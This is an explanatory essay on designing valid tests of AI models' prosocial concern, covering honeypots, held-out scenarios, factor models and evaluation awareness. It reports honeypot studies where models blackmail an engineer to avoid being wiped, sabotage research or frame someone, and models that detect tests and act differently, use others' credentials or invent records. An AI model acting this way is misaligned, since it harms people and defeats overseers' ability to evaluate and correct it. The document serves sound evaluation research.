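- Models that warn Omar also tend to help in quite different situations, for example by telling a user that they have treated a friend unfairly.
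- They help about as often when they have no reason to think anyone will read the record.
- They agree less often with users who are wrong.
- Their concern scores are only modestly related to their scores on false-belief stories.

The network is useful because each prediction could turn out to be false. If models that warn Omar also approve of everything their users do, "concern" is probably the wrong name for what the test measures. A tester who skips this step is likely to measure whatever is easiest to write questions about, such as comforting replies, and call that concern.

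Kane's method lists every inference from a score to a conclusion, but Freiesleben objects that it offers little help in working out what the trait is. Kane accepted that abstract traits usually need a nomological network as well, so the two methods work well together.

The best networks come from research on people, but a model's traits may be related differently. Freiesleben accepts this but would still start from the human network, because people will read "reasoning" or "concern" in the human sense whatever a researcher intends. Networks are easier to test on models than on people, because models can be given hundreds of tests without fatigue.

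### Choosing a criterion outside the test

The tester then needs an outcome outside the test that the test should predict. For the delivery planner, this could be how often it warns people in real use, as judged by the people affected. Another model's rating would be a poor choice, since model judges and people can disagree sharply about the same behavior.

In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4 percent of papers gave some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2 percent compared their results with a more realistic setting. Without an outside criterion, developers can raise a score without learning whether anyone benefits. For example, Gong and colleagues' methods raised theory-of-mind scores without reliably making the models more helpful.

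OpenAI monitors its models during training and while they do real work inside the company. This monitoring is a better criterion than a second benchmark, but it misses some misbehavior, and safeguards that block harmful actions also hide what the model would have done next. Models that work for different users on different tasks are also hard to compare. To make comparisons fairer, OpenAI has several models continue the same real conversations, with identifying details removed.

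### Sampling situations in which helping has a cost

A model has no money or free time to give up, so a tester has to create the sacrifice by giving it a goal that conflicts with helping. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, use "honeypots", invented situations in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a company plans to wipe an AI system. The system has read emails about an engineer's affair and could blackmail him to prevent the wipe.

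The conflict must involve a goal that the model normally pursues. If the delivery planner finishes only 60 percent of its schedules when nothing gets in the way, abandoning one for Omar's sake is weak evidence of concern. The tester should therefore include versions without a conflict to measure how reliably the model pursues the goal. Other versions should say that Omar already knows about the recall, because otherwise a model that drops its work at every safety notice would get full marks.

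How the tester picks the situations also matters. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3 percent of the benchmarks took all their items from easily available data, and another 27.0 percent took some of them from it. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how the model does with larger numbers. A test of concern that borrows famous moral dilemmas has a similar fault, because most chances to help someone are less dramatic.

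It is better to define the range of situations and sample from all of it. The tester could combine three kinds of people (a user, a colleague, a stranger), three kinds of downside to helping (a missed deadline, lost points, an annoyed user), two levels of harm, and the presence or absence of monitoring. Ten situations for each of the 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations gives the 360 in the example. If helping has no downside in any of the situations, a model that helps only when it is convenient will score as well as one that also helps when it is inconvenient.

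### Holding out situations unlike the training

Developers train models to behave well, so a good result may show only that the training covered the test. Kutasov and colleagues measured this by training copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and testing them on three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The original model misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average across the same honeypots.

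| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with good behavior and ethical reasons for it | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

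The last two methods did equally well on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit of many kinds of bad behavior, and report that training on similar honeypots did not reduce misbehavior there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. They warn that training directly on cases like the test is risky because it makes bad behavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

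Training on advice carried over further, even though the user, not the model, had to decide in those conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think it worked because the data explained why some choices are better than others. The quality of the explanations mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior rate in the honeypots was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

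However, the advice data somewhat resembled the honeypots, because in both someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. Learning to give good advice about that temptation might help a model resist it without making the model more patient with a lonely user. The experiments also come from one company, which used an older version of its own audit. The results are good evidence that success on familiar cases can fail to generalize, but weaker evidence about how far training on advice generalizes.

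The tester should hold out whole categories of the 360 situations, such as every situation in which the downside is an annoyed user, and keep them from everyone who prepares training data. If the tester held out a random tenth instead, the model might have trained on nearly identical cases. Timing can help too. Anthropic had finished the main text training of the models in these experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so the text used at that stage could not have included the published scenario.

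A test should also vary superficial details. In one honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated that version as fiction and followed its expectations of how AIs behave in stories. A test that always used the name Claude would have missed the difference.

### Measuring two traits by two methods

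Every method of measurement affects the scores. A model may write well about moral problems in stories but act badly when carrying out a task. Testers therefore need at least two methods, and they need to measure both understanding and concern with each to see whether the two traits are distinct. Psychologists call the table of correlations among these scores a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose a researcher tests many models in two ways. In the story method, a model answers questions about a situation like Omar's. The understanding question is whether Omar knows about the recall, and the concern question is what the planner should do. In the task method, the model plans deliveries. Its understanding score depends on whether its messages fit what each driver knows, and its concern score depends on whether it gives up the schedule to warn someone. The numbers in this table are invented.

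| | Understanding, stories | Concern, stories | Understanding, tasks | Concern, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, stories | – | | | |
| Concern, stories | 0.33 | – | | |
| Understanding, tasks | 0.56 | 0.17 | – | |
| Concern, tasks | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.33 | – |

This pattern would support the claim that concern is a disposition separate from understanding. The two concern scores come from different methods, yet they correlate more strongly (0.56) than concern and understanding scores from the same method do (0.33). A model's concern score in the stories therefore predicts its concern score in the tasks better than its understanding score does.

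The numbers follow from a latent-factor model, which extends the equation for questionnaire answers to several traits at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this method to benchmarks. Its basic form is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f its unobserved traits, L the loadings of each score on each trait, and e error. To count as measures of the trait "concern", two tests should both have positive loadings on that trait, and a test of something else should have a lower loading on it.

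In the invented example, f contains the two traits and an extra factor for each method. Every score has a loading of 0.75 on its trait and 0.40 on its method, and the two traits correlate at 0.3:

same trait, different methods: 0.75² ≈ 0.56

different traits, same method: 0.75² × 0.3 + 0.40² ≈ 0.33

different traits, different methods: 0.75² × 0.3 ≈ 0.17

Other loadings produce patterns that would count against a separate disposition. These numbers are invented too.

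| Scores compared | Separate traits | Mostly the method | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

In the middle column, a score mainly shows how well a model handles stories or tasks. In the last column, "concern" is the same thing as capability. A researcher who used only stories would see one correlation between the traits, 0.33, 0.62 or 0.68, and could not tell which explanation was right. Real data would also require more than four scores, because four are enough to infer the loadings from the correlations only if all the loadings of each kind are equal.

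Research on existing benchmarks suggests that the last pattern is a serious possibility. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, from formal logic to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and in the simplest analysis a single factor accounted for 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance. Part of the correlation arises because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

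Size could distort the invented results in the same way. If it correlated at 0.6 with both concern scores, their correlation after adjusting for size would be

(0.56 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.31

That would still be some evidence of a common trait, but much less than 0.56 suggests.

Kearns proposes a version of the factor model in which a language model's size influences its abilities. The largest factor then accounts for only 41 percent of the shared variance, but most of this drop seems to come from another change, which lets scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. A version with the curve but without size gives almost the same split. Kearns's version also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than an existing method did for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The method is a sensible way to look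 for separate traits, but it has not yet shown that concern is one, because none of the 19 tasks was designed to measure it.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before seeing any results, the tester should write down the main comparison, the rules for excluding a model or a situation, and what counts as one case. These choices can change the conclusion. In the FACET results, leaving out one model turned a weak correlation into a strong one, so a tester who chose exclusions after seeing the results could have reported either.

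For correlations like those in the invented matrix, the sample size is the number of models, not the number of runs. If 12 models each took the test 100 times, treating every run as a separate case would give the correlation of 0.56 a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.60. Treating each model as one case gives an interval of −0.02 to 0.86, which includes zero.

Even a sample of 12 models may provide less information than a sample of 12 people, because developers often build new models from existing ones. Kearns describes an earlier study of the same leaderboard that cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Kearns also notes that companies may release only models that did well in their own tests, and that the models in use change quickly. A correlation found in this year's models may therefore not hold for next year's.

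For a claim about one particular model, such as the delivery planner, the 360 situations are the cases.

Only 16.0 percent of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers could not easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

### When a model recognizes the test

A test can follow all of this advice and still mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to evaluators with "I think you're testing me". Similar remarks appeared in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic said it still judged the model safe, but took the remarks as an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

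The problem has grown since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to mention being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests of GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, according to Transformer. OpenAI also acknowledged that evaluation awareness limits what its own alignment results show. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These measurements probably miss some cases, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

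Suppose, as an invented example, that the delivery planner warns people 99 percent of the time when it detects a test situation and 80 percent of the time otherwise. If it detects 13 percent of the test situations, it will score about 82 percent, close to its behavior in real use. If it detects 90 percent of them, it will score about 97 percent and appear to meet the developer's claim.

Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how someone is testing or scoring them) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though its absolute scores were inaccurate. OpenAI suggests that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks a test is for. For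 example, a model might ignore a warning because it assumes that the test is about finishing the task.

This is encouraging for comparisons between models, but the study was about obeying warnings, and a model might treat a test of kindness differently. The result also does not support a claim about a fixed rate, such as 95 percent, which the tester can check only by comparing the test with real use. Building tests from real conversations helps, but OpenAI reports that small inconsistencies in simulated tools can still reveal to a model that it is being tested, and that newer models are better at noticing them.

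### Whether behavior can settle the question

Some people will object that no test of behavior can reveal a disposition. A model that cares about people and a model that only acts as if it does when someone might be watching will behave identically whenever the second model recognizes a test, so no number of passes on such tests can tell them apart.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom's account of validity gives this objection a theoretical basis. As Freiesleben describes it, a test measures a trait only if the trait exists and differences in the trait cause differences in the scores. If a model acts kindly to pass the test, something other than concern causes its high score. To meet Borsboom's standard, researchers would have to find something inside the model that amounts to concern and show that it produces the behavior. Freiesleben points out that research on the inner workings of models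 has mostly explained narrow things, such as how a model adds numbers or represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

Freiesleben replies that words such as "reasoning" can usefully describe and predict what a model does even if nobody has found a matching part inside it. This reply is stronger for a prosocial disposition, because that term already means a tendency to act in certain ways, including when acting requires a sacrifice or nobody is watching. If a model helped people in all those situations, there would be nothing more to discover about its conduct, though its motive might still matter for other reasons, such as whether it deserves praise. A model that only pretends to care acts differently from a caring one when it thinks nobody is watching, and a tester can look for that difference in monitored real use or in tests the model fails to recognize.

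This reply works well for ordinary conduct but is much weaker for rare situations with very high stakes, where a model might do something terrible after years of behaving well. A model that fails in 1 percent of situations would still pass a test of 300 randomly chosen ones about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Passing such a test therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent, which would be alarming if each failure could kill people.

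OpenAI searches for such failures with AI agents that repeatedly change a situation in response to what the model does. This way, it has caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. A search like this can refute a claim about disposition much faster than random sampling, but it cannot prove one, because a better search might still find a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the honeypots built by Kutasov and colleagues, but they likewise write that their methods cannot yet rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.
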